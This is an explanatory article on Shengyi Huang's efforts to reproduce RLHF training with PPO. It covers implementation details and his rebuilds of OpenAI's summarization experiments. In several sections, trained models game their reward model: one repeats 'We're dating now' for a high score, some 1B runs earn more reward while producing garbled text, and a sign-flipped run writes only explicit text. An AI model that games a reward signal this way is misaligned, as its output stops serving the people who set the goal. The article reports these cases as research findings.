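# Shengyi Huang on Openness and Reproducibility in Alignment Research

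## Who Huang is and what he argues

Shengyi Huang, also known as Costa Huang, is a computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. He created CleanRL, a library of reinforcement-learning code, and led two public projects to rebuild OpenAI's early work on training language models from human judgments. Developers use that technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to turn a model that merely continues text into one that gives answers people prefer. It is one of the basic tools of AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to do what people intend. Huang argues that outsiders should be able to reproduce this training, and that small coding choices, which papers often omit, can determine whether it works.

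Huang worked on games before he moved to language models. As a doctoral student at Drexel University in Philadelphia, he described his field as game artificial intelligence. His dissertation, *Reproducible and efficient deep reinforcement learning* (2023), written under Santiago Ontañón, deals partly with agents for real-time strategy games. By April 2024, according to the biography for his University of Maryland talk, *CleanRL / Cleanba* (2024), he was a machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and the software to run them. He then worked at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. The citation in *Welcome to Open Instruct*, the site for Ai2's training code, lists him as fourth author of Tülu 3, a published recipe for post-training, which is all the training that follows once a model has learned to predict text. His 2026 profile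 names the start-up Periodic Labs as his employer.

### How RLHF works

After its initial training, a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), which doesn't necessarily produce text a person would want to read. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) describe the usual three-step remedy in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*.

The work begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT): the developer trains the model further on example answers, in their case summaries that people had written of Reddit posts. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. From these comparisons the developer trains a reward model, which starts as a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single score. The training minimizes this loss:

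$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\big], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_c* the answer the person chose, *y_r* the one they rejected, and *r* the score from a reward model with weights φ. E is the average over all the comparisons, and σ converts the gap between the two scores into a probability that a person would prefer the chosen answer. If both answers get the same score, that probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Because the loss depends only on the gap, adding the same amount to every score would not change it.

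In the last step the SFT model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to earn a higher reward:

$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here π_θ is the model in training and π^SFT is the model it started from. *D*_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities π_θ gives to answers have drifted from those of π^SFT, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The whole deduction is called the KL penalty. Without it, the model could produce odd text that happens to score well.

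In code the penalty accrues token by token. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a post by Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra, contains a worked case with a three-token answer. After one update, the log-probabilities of the three tokens differ from those under the starting model by −0.33, −0.04 and +0.64, a net drift of 0.26. At β = 0.15, the value with which OpenAI's code began, the deduction comes to about 0.04, against a reward-model score of 0.4 that arrives only on the last token. (The post prints the penalty with a plus sign. The formula above, and the purpose of the penalty, require a minus.)

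The algorithm in that last step is usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017. For every token, PPO divides its probability under the updated model by its probability before the update. It multiplies this ratio by an "advantage", an estimate of how much better the outcome was than a separate value model had predicted. PPO then stops rewarding changes that push the ratio beyond a narrow band, 0.8 to 1.2 in the 2024 work. This limits the size of each update, and the KL penalty separately limits the total distance from the starting model.

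Three other methods come up in Huang's work. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model, which avoids PPO's need to hold three or four models in memory. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) bases the reward on a check, such as whether the answer to a sum is right, instead of on a model of human preferences. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) judges each answer against other answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't need PPO's value model.

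### From Atari to language models

The finding that details of code matter predates Huang's work. In 2020, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues compared PPO with its predecessor, trust region policy optimization, in *Implementation Matters in Deep RL*. They found that "code-level optimizations", additions that appear only in the code or as side remarks in a paper, accounted for most of PPO's gain in reward, and the algorithm's main idea accounted for much less.

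Huang was the lead author of *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), an inventory published on the blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. He and his co-authors went through the revision history of OpenAI's PPO code, rebuilt the algorithm from scratch, and linked each detail to the line of code where it occurs. Thirteen details are general. The others apply to Atari games (nine), robotics tasks (nine), networks with memory (five) and games that take several choices at once (one).

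One of the thirteen concerns Adam, the optimizer that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Adam divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a small constant, epsilon, which keeps the division stable. OpenAI's code set epsilon to 0.00001. The default is a thousand times smaller in PyTorch and a hundred times smaller in TensorFlow, both standard machine-learning libraries. The PPO paper does not mention the value, and it was not a setting in the code. A reader who worked from the paper alone would most likely have used a different number without knowing it.

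The same post illustrates the problem with scores for the Atari game Breakout. The PPO paper reported 274.8, and OpenAI's documentation for a 2018 revision of the code reported 114.26. Huang and his co-authors measured about 409 with the last revision, from January 2020. These scores come from different sources and are not a controlled comparison, but they differ so much that a Breakout score for "PPO" means little unless the reader knows which implementation produced it. The co-authors used 400 as a rule of thumb because, in their experience, public PPO code that could not reach it had usually missed some of the details.

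The list shows what someone must copy to get OpenAI's results, but not which of the 37 details make PPO work. Huang and his co-authors set out to match those results and did not switch details off one at a time to measure each effect. Earlier studies had already done so for some details, with unfavorable results. For example, PPO's clipping of the value model's updates brought no measurable benefit in tests by Engstrom and colleagues, and a larger study by Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues suggested that it hurts performance. Huang and his co-authors still copied it to stay faithful to OpenAI's implementation.

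The co-authors said this was so laborious, even though OpenAI had published its code, because "modularity disperses implementation details". Most libraries divide an algorithm among many files so that a programmer can work on one without understanding the others. The co-authors granted that this is good engineering practice, but a researcher who needs to see every choice has to search through all those files.

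Huang's remedy was CleanRL, which predates the post. In *CleanRL* (2021), Huang, Dossa and colleagues put each algorithm and everything specific to its task in a single file. Their PPO for Atari takes 337 lines and matches the performance of a well-regarded modular library on Breakout. By their count, users of other libraries have to understand seven to fifteen files, which can run to thousands of lines. A reader can also find the nine Atari details by comparing two CleanRL files, which differ by about 30 lines. The drawback is duplicate code, which is tedious to maintain. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the paper in 2022, according to the reference list of *Open RL Benchmark* (2024).

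Readable code does not guarantee reproducibility, however. Ben Bales, who worked at the same company as Huang and had watched him present, wrote in *Details of implementation of machine learning algorithms* (2022) that results in this field can be tricky to reproduce "even when code is shared". Bales was referring to unexplained details, and Huang later found another cause in the hardware.

Large training runs often split the work between "actors", processes that play the game and collect data, and a "learner", which updates the model and sends new versions to the actors. In *Cleanba*, Huang, Weng and colleagues (2023) compared two sets of runs of one such system. The settings were identical, except that in one set the learner paused for a second after each update to mimic a slower machine. The actors switched to a newer model 12 or 13 times during a 240-step stretch of play in the normal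 runs, but only about once in the delayed runs. The learning curves differed visibly across ten seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices). Huang and colleagues chose conditions that would exaggerate the effect and showed it in only one game, so the experiment establishes that the problem exists but not how common it is.

Their fix was a queue. After the first rounds, it makes the learner always train on data from the second-latest model, however fast the machine is. In tests on 57 Atari games, Cleanba produced similar learning curves on one graphics processor and on eight. It also uses Huang's preferred format, with each algorithm in a single file of about 700 lines, according to the *Cleanba* poster by Huang, Weng and colleagues.

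In his talk at Maryland on 23 April 2024, Huang presented the two libraries together and described CleanRL as "highly transparent and hackable". The talk's abstract also mentions a routine that checks for lost performance whenever someone reorganizes the code. This is a sensible precaution, and Huang had already traced the revisions of OpenAI's PPO and the scores that went with them.

### Three positions and the evidence for them

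The position Huang has acted on most is that RLHF should be openly reproducible. In the 2022 post, he and his co-authors gave their plainest instruction to researchers, writing about PPO research in general: "Always open source your code whenever possible and make sure the code runs." In March 2024, Huang and colleagues applied the standard to RLHF, calling their reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work "fully open source and transparent". This describes their own release and is not a demand on other laboratories, though the project is hard to read as anything but an argument by example.

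The 2024 paper also explains why the open-source community had struggled to reproduce OpenAI's RLHF pipeline. RLHF has many subtle details that can upset training. The resulting models take a long time to train and are hard to evaluate on general instructions, since someone might have to judge 800 lines of generated code. If OpenAI had published all its code and settings, that would have largely solved the problem of details, but evaluation would still have been hard and training slow. Huang and his co-authors dealt with both by choosing an easier task, writing short summaries, which are quicker to generate and judge.

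In the abstract of his December 2023 dissertation, Huang wrote that implementation details, "often left out of academic publications, have a significant impact on algorithm behavior". He was writing about reinforcement learning in general. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Liu and von Werra, 2024) extends the point to language models, and its conference abstract refers to RLHF details "that are often overlooked". The argument is that such omissions make results hard to build on, because if a new method beats an old one and the two programs also differ in a dozen unlisted ways, nobody can tell which difference produced the gain. Engstrom and colleagues had found this problem with PPO itself. In the 2022 post, Huang and his co-authors recommended single-file implementations partly because a line-by-line comparison exposes every change.

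There is weaker evidence that Huang holds the third position, that open code, data and models let outsiders check post-training, and it consists mostly of what he released. On 11 February 2025 Huang (2025) wrote on the social network Bluesky, "All of our research artifacts are fully open source and released", about a set of Ai2 models. On 13 March he announced that Ai2 would also release intermediate checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through its RLVR training, and on 1 May he noted that the team had done so again, "as always". Such copies would let outsiders examine how a model changed during training as well as how it ended up, but Huang does not make that argument in his posts, which only announce the files. Ai2 has come closer to making it. According to Data Phoenix's *What is Tülu 3?*, the institute complained that closed developers were advancing post-training at the expense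 of reproducibility and of a clear understanding of its effects. Huang helped write Tülu 3 and presumably agrees with the institute.

Huang's positions appear almost entirely in technical papers, code, tutorials and short posts about training runs, most of them written with co-authors or on behalf of a team. These works address whether results can be reproduced and what that requires. Huang says nothing in them about AI regulation or catastrophic risk from AI, and his support for open releases does not indicate his views on either.

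## Rebuilding OpenAI's 2019 training code

In their October 2023 Hugging Face post, Huang and colleagues described their attempt to rebuild OpenAI's first public RLHF program. They wanted to match OpenAI's results on two writing tasks, list the implementation details involved, and offer a short, readable version of the code. They called the work educational and referred anyone who wanted to train larger models to TRL, Hugging Face's RLHF library. The conference version adds that they were moving the method from TensorFlow 1 to PyTorch and JAX, the libraries most open-source developers now use.

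OpenAI had released the code with a 2019 paper by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, which applied RLHF to four tasks. In two of them, a model continued a book excerpt for 24 tokens, and people picked the best of four continuations. The sentiment task rewarded happy continuations, and the descriptiveness task rewarded vivid physical detail. Training on about 5,000 of these choices produced models that labelers preferred to the untrained one in 88% of comparisons for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. In the other two tasks, the model summarized Reddit posts and news articles.

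Huang and colleagues chose this code despite its age because OpenAI had evaluated and benchmarked it well, which made it a convincing reference for checking a rebuild. They ran OpenAI's program and their own on the sentiment and descriptiveness tasks and compared the learning curves, which plot the reward as training proceeds. They reported that the curves were "nearly identical". Matching the curves is a more demanding test than matching final scores, since two programs can reach the same score after learning differently. The test was still narrow, because the team did not ask people to judge the new model's writing.

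### What OpenAI's release lacked

The code had been public for four years but was still not easy to run. Part of OpenAI's data had disappeared or become corrupted, so Huang and colleagues substituted similar datasets from Hugging Face. They said the change "may or may not cause a performance difference". In *About bookCorpus and tldr/train-subset.json*, a thread on the page for one of Huang's datasets, a user named shuyuthriving asked for OpenAI's missing book passages and Reddit posts. According to the thread, those files are no longer available.

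The hardware requirements were just as restrictive. OpenAI's program could not run on a single V100, a graphics processor that Nvidia introduced in 2017, because it could not process a large batch in smaller pieces. Eight V100s with 16 GB each ran out of memory, and eight of the newer A100s did not work with TensorFlow 1. That left eight V100s with 32 GB each. Amazon was the only cloud provider that offered this configuration, and only on one type of machine.

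The release also covered less than the paper did. Ziegler and colleagues obtained their main results with a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2, but their public code works only with a 124-million-parameter version and omits the system that collected fresh human judgments during training. Huang and colleagues could therefore match the public code, but nobody outside OpenAI could have used it to repeat the paper's main experiments.

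### Padding and temperature

The post lists twenty numbered details and covers a twenty-first, the optimizer, in a separate section. Most of them look minor, such as the treatment of padding.

A language model processes several texts at once, and they must all have the same length, so the program fills the short ones with meaningless padding tokens. GPT-2 also receives a position number for each token. Suppose the prompt is "usually" followed by two padding tokens, and the answer is ", he would". If the program numbers all six tokens from left to right, starting at 0, the comma gets position 3. The model then treats the text as though two words were missing between "usually" and the comma.

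OpenAI's code avoids this by leaving the padding out of its count. It assigns the positions 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, so the comma comes directly after "usually", at position 1, and "he" and "would" follow at 2 and 3. Huang and colleagues got the same outputs from Hugging Face's software by putting the padding on the left and supplying corrected position numbers themselves. But the software makes this correction automatically when it generates text, and a comment in their sample code warns that generation "collapsed" when they supplied the numbers there too. Neither function would have stopped with an error message if given the wrong setting.

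Nathan Lambert, who wrote a textbook on RLHF, gives a similar warning in his course slides. He says the hardest bugs in this kind of training are silent coding mistakes, such as wrong masking (failing to hide padding from the model), rather than mathematical errors. His view is not entirely independent of Huang's, since Huang's post thanks him for discussions.

The other detail is the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks the next token. The model gives every possible token a raw score, and the program divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1. At 0.7, the value OpenAI used for the two writing tasks, they become 81% and 19%.

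The program needs the model's token probabilities twice, first to write an answer and later to calculate how far training has moved the model. It must divide the logits by the temperature both times. Otherwise, PPO and the KL penalty use different probabilities from those that generated the text. When Huang and colleagues left out the second division in what they called an informal test, KL rose faster than expected and performance got worse. They gave no figures for the size of the effect.

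Ziegler and colleagues had already described this detail in their paper, explaining that they divided the model's outputs by the temperature so that sampling and training would agree. They also reported several other items on Huang's list, including the normalization of rewards and a fixed score of −1 for continuations without a period in the right place. For these details, the post is useful mainly because it shows where the published choices occur in the code and how to carry them over to other software.

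### The Adam optimizer

The Adam optimizer provides the best evidence that an unreported detail can matter. The 2022 inventory had already listed OpenAI's value for the optimizer's epsilon constant, 0.00001, but a programmer who entered that value in PyTorch would still have trained the model differently than OpenAI did.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, *m* of its gradients and *v* of their squares. Both start at zero, so they are too small during the first steps, and Adam scales them up to compensate. PyTorch scales up *v* first and then adds epsilon. TensorFlow adds epsilon to the square root of the uncorrected *v* and applies the correction to the step as a whole. Huang and colleagues rearranged the two rules so that they differ in only one place:

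$$\text{PyTorch:}\quad \theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\alpha\,\hat m_t\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}$$

$$\text{TensorFlow:}\quad \theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\alpha\,\hat m_t\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon}$$

Here θ is the weight, α the learning rate, *t* the step number and *m̂* the corrected average of the gradients. β₂ sets how slowly old gradients fade from *v*, and is usually 0.999. At step 1, the square root of 1 − 0.999 is about 0.032, so PyTorch's effective epsilon is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁷, while TensorFlow's is 1 × 10⁻⁵. The gap narrows during training, and by step 1,000 PyTorch's effective epsilon has risen to about 8 × 10⁻⁶.

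A smaller number in the denominator means a larger step. If the first gradient for a weight is 0.0001, PyTorch moves that weight by 0.91 times the learning rate and TensorFlow by 0.24 times, almost a fourfold difference. If the gradient is 0.01, the steps differ by about 3%. The mismatch mostly affects weights with small gradients early in training.

To measure the effect, Huang and colleagues recorded the prompts, answers and rewards from a run of OpenAI's program and fed them to their own program. They compared the models after two passes of training on this data, first with PyTorch's Adam and then with a version they wrote to follow TensorFlow's rule.

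| Measure | OpenAI's original | PyTorch's Adam | Corrected Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Share of ratios that PPO clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |

With PyTorch's Adam, the model moved about six times as far from its starting point as it did with the original code, measured by KL. One token became 1.81 times as likely as before, well outside the 0.8 to 1.2 range beyond which PPO stops rewarding changes. The corrected version came close to the original on every measure. Because the data was the same each time, the optimizer is a convincing explanation for the difference.

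Someone working only from the paper could hardly have avoided this problem. Ziegler and colleagues named Adam and cited the article that introduced it, but that article contains both formulas, as Huang and colleagues point out. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review, describes PPO as still an important baseline in open-source alignment work, so developers can still run into the same problem.

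It is much less clear that the difference makes the finished model worse. Huang and colleagues trained GPT-2 both ways and found roughly similar performance. But with GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, PyTorch's Adam caused much larger spikes in KL and reward. In one sentiment run, KL reached 17.5, nearly three times the target of 6 in their settings. The program raises the KL penalty when the model drifts too far, but the rule in OpenAI's paper limits each increase to 2%, so the penalty responds slowly to a sudden early jump.

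The 17.5 figure comes from the worst seed, though, not an average. Ziegler and colleagues had already noticed that runs with different seeds could end at quite different KL values. Huang and colleagues also suspected that the larger updates would compound and might explain the negative KL values other developers had encountered, but they tested neither idea.

The Adam comparison shows that two programs with identical listed settings can make measurably different updates, and that an outsider can trace the cause if the original code still runs. It doesn't show that the finished model will be worse. The team's main test, comparing learning curves, can't confirm that the optimizer is right if the small model, GPT-2, performs about equally well with either one. The trouble appeared in GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI's public code doesn't support, so the team had no original curve to compare it with.

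### The summaries that went wrong

Huang and colleagues did not try to reproduce OpenAI's summarization results, because they found the training slow and brittle. One run took almost four days and used only about 30% of the processors' capacity. It cost just under $3,000 at Amazon's price of $31.212 an hour. A careful comparison requires repeating the run with several seeds, which would have cost many times that.

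The run also failed to produce the "smart copiers" that Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI had described. OpenAI's summarization models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles, while skipping greetings and other preamble. Copying kept the summaries accurate, and the labelers preferred them even to summaries that people had written. Some labelers may have used copying as a quick check for accuracy.

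In one output that Huang and colleagues printed, the model responded to a long post about a pregnancy and an unsupportive family by repeating "We're dating now" over and over. The reward model gave this a score of 2.09. The KL divergence had reached 19.45, but the penalty subtracted only about 0.6, leaving a total reward of 1.50. Another response began with a sensible sentence about a playing card, reached the end of its text, and then continued with an unrelated news story about a jailed family. Responses continue like this because the 2019 code always generates a fixed number of tokens, even after the model has signaled that it is finished.

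Huang and colleagues priced the machine that OpenAI's program needs, so the failed run probably used the original code rather than the rebuild. That code used a much smaller model than the paper did. It also could not collect new human judgments as the model changed, and Ziegler and colleagues had found that collecting them was important for summarization. Either difference, or the replacement data, could explain the failure, but the published code was not enough to find out which did. Huang and colleagues returned to summarization in 2024, this time following a later OpenAI project.

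### Whether details matter as much elsewhere

OpenAI's own team had seen an extreme example of a small change having large effects. While reorganizing their code, Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the reward alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the same mistake also reversed the KL penalty, which kept the text fluent. The team had told labelers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else. The team was asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

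Engstrom and colleagues provide more systematic evidence in their comparison of PPO with trust region policy optimization (TRPO). They trained simulated robots with each algorithm, with and without the extras in OpenAI's PPO code, and used at least 80 trained agents for each estimate. On a walking task, the extras raised PPO's average reward from 2,735 to 3,292. TRPO without the extras scored 2,791, slightly more than PPO without them. On a task with a humanoid robot, TRPO with the extras scored 1,030, compared with 806 for standard PPO.

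These results support Huang's general argument, but they concern a different kind of detail. Engstrom and colleagues studied additions meant to change how an algorithm works. In a footnote, they excluded choices that are not meant to change it, such as whether to use PyTorch or TensorFlow. The Adam case falls into this excluded category, since the choice of library altered the training unintentionally.

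For language models, the closest comparison is *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023), which appeared three months before Huang's post. The team, from Fudan University and ByteDance, cited the 2022 list of 37 details and tested many such choices on a model with 7 billion parameters. Training became stable over long runs when they penalized drift from the starting model, and it failed when they skipped supervised fine-tuning. When they added a bonus for varied word choice, changing one threshold by just 10% made training collapse.

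Other choices hardly mattered. Limiting the size of the gradients made no clear difference, and the value model could start from either the SFT model or the reward model with similar results. Scaling the rewards, which had helped Engstrom and colleagues' simulated robots, did not stabilize Zheng and colleagues' language model. A detail can therefore matter in one setting but not another, and the 2023 list, like the 2022 one, mostly does not establish which details matter. Zheng and colleagues mainly tested one size of model and aimed for stable training more than for better answers, so their tests do not show whether such details matter more in larger models, as the GPT-2 XL runs had suggested.

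## Rebuilding OpenAI's summarization results

In March 2024, Huang and five co-authors took up summarization, a task the 2023 project had set aside. They set out to reproduce OpenAI's second attempt at it, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. For that paper, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had trained models on Reddit posts whose authors had added their own summaries, labeled "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read").

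OpenAI's team used larger models than in 2019, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers also coached their labelers closely, because the earlier labelers had favored summaries that the researchers considered poor. Labelers preferred the smaller model's summaries to the Reddit users' own in 61% of comparisons, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had learned only from example summaries.

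This time OpenAI published the human comparisons and the code to run its 1.3-billion-parameter models, but not the training code. Huang and colleagues therefore could not run their own program alongside OpenAI's, as they had for the Adam problem, and had to work out the training procedure from the paper, the partial code and the behavior of the released model.

### Design and results

Huang and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI, in sizes of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They ran SFT, reward modeling and PPO on each size with four seeds. PPO ran for one million episodes, and in each episode the model wrote one summary and the reward model scored it. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 then compared the summaries with those written by the Reddit users for accuracy, coverage and coherence. The researchers randomized the order of the two summaries in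 each comparison because language models used as judges can favor one position.

Huang and colleagues used one learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁶, for every training stage and model size. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tried at least seven rates for each supervised model and each reward model. For PPO, their initial rate was five times as high for the small model and more than twice as high for the large one. They also trained between three and ten copies of each reward model with different seeds and kept the best. The 2024 approach is easier to repeat and shows how much results vary by chance, but it departs from OpenAI's procedure.

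The reward models allow the cleanest check, because OpenAI's data include human choices held back from training.

| Pythia reward model | Accuracy on Reddit summaries | Accuracy on news summaries | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8% | 62.7% | about 40% |
| 2.8B | 66.9% | 66.5% | 72.6% |
| 6.9B | 68.9% | 68.6% | 76.7% |

An accuracy of 69% is close to human agreement, since OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another only 72% of the time on the training data. The news figures are encouraging because the Pythia reward models had trained only on Reddit posts. OpenAI's reward models had matched its labelers on news summaries 62.4% and 66.5% of the time, which is close to the Pythia results at similar sizes. The gain from size is also similar, as Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling a reward model's size added about 1.8 percentage points on Reddit summaries, and the Pythia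 figures work out to about 2.2.

The accuracy behind these averages varied widely across OpenAI's data. The 1B model was right 50.8% of the time on one batch of comparisons, which is about chance, and 77.1% of the time on another. Huang and colleagues found little documentation that would explain the gap.

They also trained DPO models on the same comparisons in the same order. The DPO models predicted human choices less accurately than the reward models did at all three sizes and with all four seeds. The team suspected this might be because DPO spreads its loss over every token of a summary, whereas a reward model's loss depends only on the score at the end.

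After PPO, the larger models generally won more comparisons. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9B model's summaries to the human ones nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8B and 6.9B models also outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3B model, but they are about two and five times its size. Huang and colleagues did not claim that their 1B model, the closest in size, outperformed it.

### The token that ends a summary

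One of the paper's most practical details is about how a model learns to stop. A language model ends its output with a special end-of-text token. Programmers often reuse this token as padding to avoid defining another, but training code normally excludes padding from the loss. If the two tokens are the same, the code also excludes the real end of each summary, and the model never learns to stop. Giving padding its own token fixes this.

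The end-of-text token matters again when the reward model scores a summary. The model produces a number at every token but is trained only on the one at the end-of-text token, so a summary without that token has no defined reward. Huang and colleagues found that the numbers at other tokens were almost always negative.

Huang and colleagues had to guess how OpenAI had dealt with this. They noticed that the released model always finished within 48 tokens. They suspected that OpenAI's program generated 48 tokens every time, discarded whatever followed the end-of-text token, and assigned a score of −1 if that token was missing, much as the 2019 code had done for a missing period. They adopted this procedure and called it the "EOS trick" (for "end of sequence").

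Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for a training program that follows the 2024 paper, now uses the same name for a different calculation. It recommends the trick but describes it as subtracting a fixed penalty from the score. Suppose the reward model gives an unfinished summary a score of 3. The summary gets −1 under Huang and colleagues' rule, but 2 in Hugging Face's program with a penalty of 1. With that penalty, a model could still score well without learning to stop.

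### Differences between the paper and the code

A new reward model's scoring layer begins with random weights. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they drew these weights from the distribution

$$\mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\ \frac{1}{d_{\text{model}}+1}\right)$$

where *d*_model is the number of values the model uses to represent each token. OpenAI's code uses a standard deviation of 1/√(*d*_model + 1). For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, *d*_model is 2,048. If the printed fraction is a standard deviation, it comes to about 0.0005, while the code's value is about 0.022. The initial weights would differ by a factor of 45.

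The contradiction may be only notational. Statisticians usually write the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, in that position, and on that reading the formula and the code agree exactly. But many software functions take a standard deviation, so a programmer who copied the fraction into one would get the wrong weights. Stiennon and colleagues had found that this layer's starting weights affected the results, which is partly why they trained several copies of each reward model.

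The 2024 team also missed a detail that OpenAI had published, which was the set of posts used for PPO. Huang and colleagues knew that OpenAI had run PPO for a million episodes, but the SFT training set contained only 116,722 posts. They made "an educated guess" that OpenAI had gone through those posts repeatedly, about 8.6 times. According to an appendix by Stiennon and colleagues, PPO used a larger set of 287,790 posts, of which they held back about 5%. A million episodes would cover the remaining posts about 3.7 times. The set could be larger because PPO doesn't need human-written summaries, so OpenAI could include posts whose summaries were too short, too long or otherwise unsuitable for SFT.

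The Pythia models were therefore trained on each post more than twice as often as OpenAI's had been, and on a narrower selection of posts. The effect on the results is unknown. The mistake also complicates Huang's argument about omissions, because it shows that a reproduction can go wrong even over a detail that the original authors reported.

### Higher reward, worse summaries

Two of the 1B runs failed even though they earned a higher total reward after the KL penalty. Their KL reached about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 rated their summaries above the human ones less than 20% of the time. With β at 0.05, a KL of 85 subtracts 4.25 points from the reward, so the reward model's scores must have more than made up for the penalty. The failed models ran words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

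Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same general problem, which they called over-optimization. They trained a series of models with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked labelers to judge the summaries, which improved at first and then got worse. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. The failed Pythia runs are consistent with OpenAI's findings and weren't necessarily caused by a coding error.

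The 1B reward model also agreed with the judge, GPT-3.5, in only about 40% of comparisons, which is less often than chance. A model trained to score well on it could therefore easily do badly when GPT-3.5 judged its summaries. This doesn't explain why other 1B runs avoided the problem. If the team had trained only one 1B model, it could have reported either a success or a failure, depending on the seed.

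### What the team released

Huang and colleagues published their code, training logs and 36 checkpoints, which cover SFT, reward and PPO models in three sizes with four seeds each. Because the set includes every seed, it presumably contains the over-optimized 1B models, which outsiders can examine without having to recreate the failure.

Rerunning the whole project is harder. Huang posted instructions in *summarize_from_feedback_details*, under his GitHub username, vwxyzjn. They reduce the work to a few commands but require a cluster of machines with eight H100s (Nvidia data-center processors) each. The original work also took a lot of computing. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days, the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 320 days, for the PPO stage of their largest model alone.

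Other developers have already saved some of that cost by using the checkpoints. Hugging Face ran PPO with its own program, using the released 1B SFT and reward models. With GPT-4o mini as judge, the SFT model won 33.0% of comparisons and the PPO model won 64.7%. The released files evidently work outside the code that produced them, and a 1B model can improve without collapsing. However, this is not an independent replication, since Huang was working at Hugging Face in 2024 and had contributed to its RLHF library.

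### How faithful the reproduction was

Huang and colleagues called their work a "high-fidelity reproduction", a description that fits the procedure better than the final scores. They followed OpenAI's three stages and used its human comparisons, its KL coefficient and most of its PPO settings. But they trained Pythia models instead of OpenAI's GPT-3-style models, and used GPT-3.5 instead of human labelers to judge the summaries. Because the judges differed, the win rate of nearly 80% can't be compared with OpenAI's figures. It also comes from the best 6.9B model, not an average over seeds.

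Using GPT-3.5 as the judge also limits the project's openness. Anyone can inspect the Pythia models and their training data, but GPT-3.5 is closed, so outsiders can't examine why it rates one summary above another.

Summary length also complicates the comparison, because the Pythia models wrote longer summaries after PPO than the SFT models did, and a longer summary can cover more of a post. To address the same problem at OpenAI, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted labelers' choices from which two systems were being compared and the ratio of the summaries' lengths, then set the lengths equal. This lowered their models' win rates by about five percentage points, to about 65% for the largest. Length accounted for roughly a third of that model's advantage over its supervised counterpart.

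Huang and colleagues answered the objection by plotting win rates against the ratio of model summary length to human summary length. At every length, the PPO models beat the SFT models, which is good evidence that PPO did more than make the summaries longer. But the plot doesn't give a length-adjusted version of the 80% figure, and the win rate still rose as summaries got longer. Huang and colleagues suggested that GPT-3.5 may simply prefer longer summaries, or that longer summaries may really be better, but their data aren't enough to tell which.

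Differences in summary length can distort comparisons between models. OpenAI's 2019 code "whitened" rewards, rescaling them within each batch by their standard deviation. When Huang and colleagues added this step, their models wrote shorter summaries and won fewer comparisons. Among summaries of similar length, however, the models performed about equally well with and without it. Whitening may therefore have lowered the overall win rate mainly by shortening the summaries, rather than by making them worse.

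### Newer techniques in 2025

By 2025, much of the research had moved from summaries to mathematical reasoning, where a program can check the answer, and researchers were recommending contradictory techniques. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) set out to test several of these techniques under the same conditions. Huang is the eleventh of the paper's sixteen authors and lists CleanRL as his affiliation. Weixun Wang, the corresponding author, had also worked on the 2024 reproduction. The study therefore continues Huang's line of work and is not an independent assessment of it.

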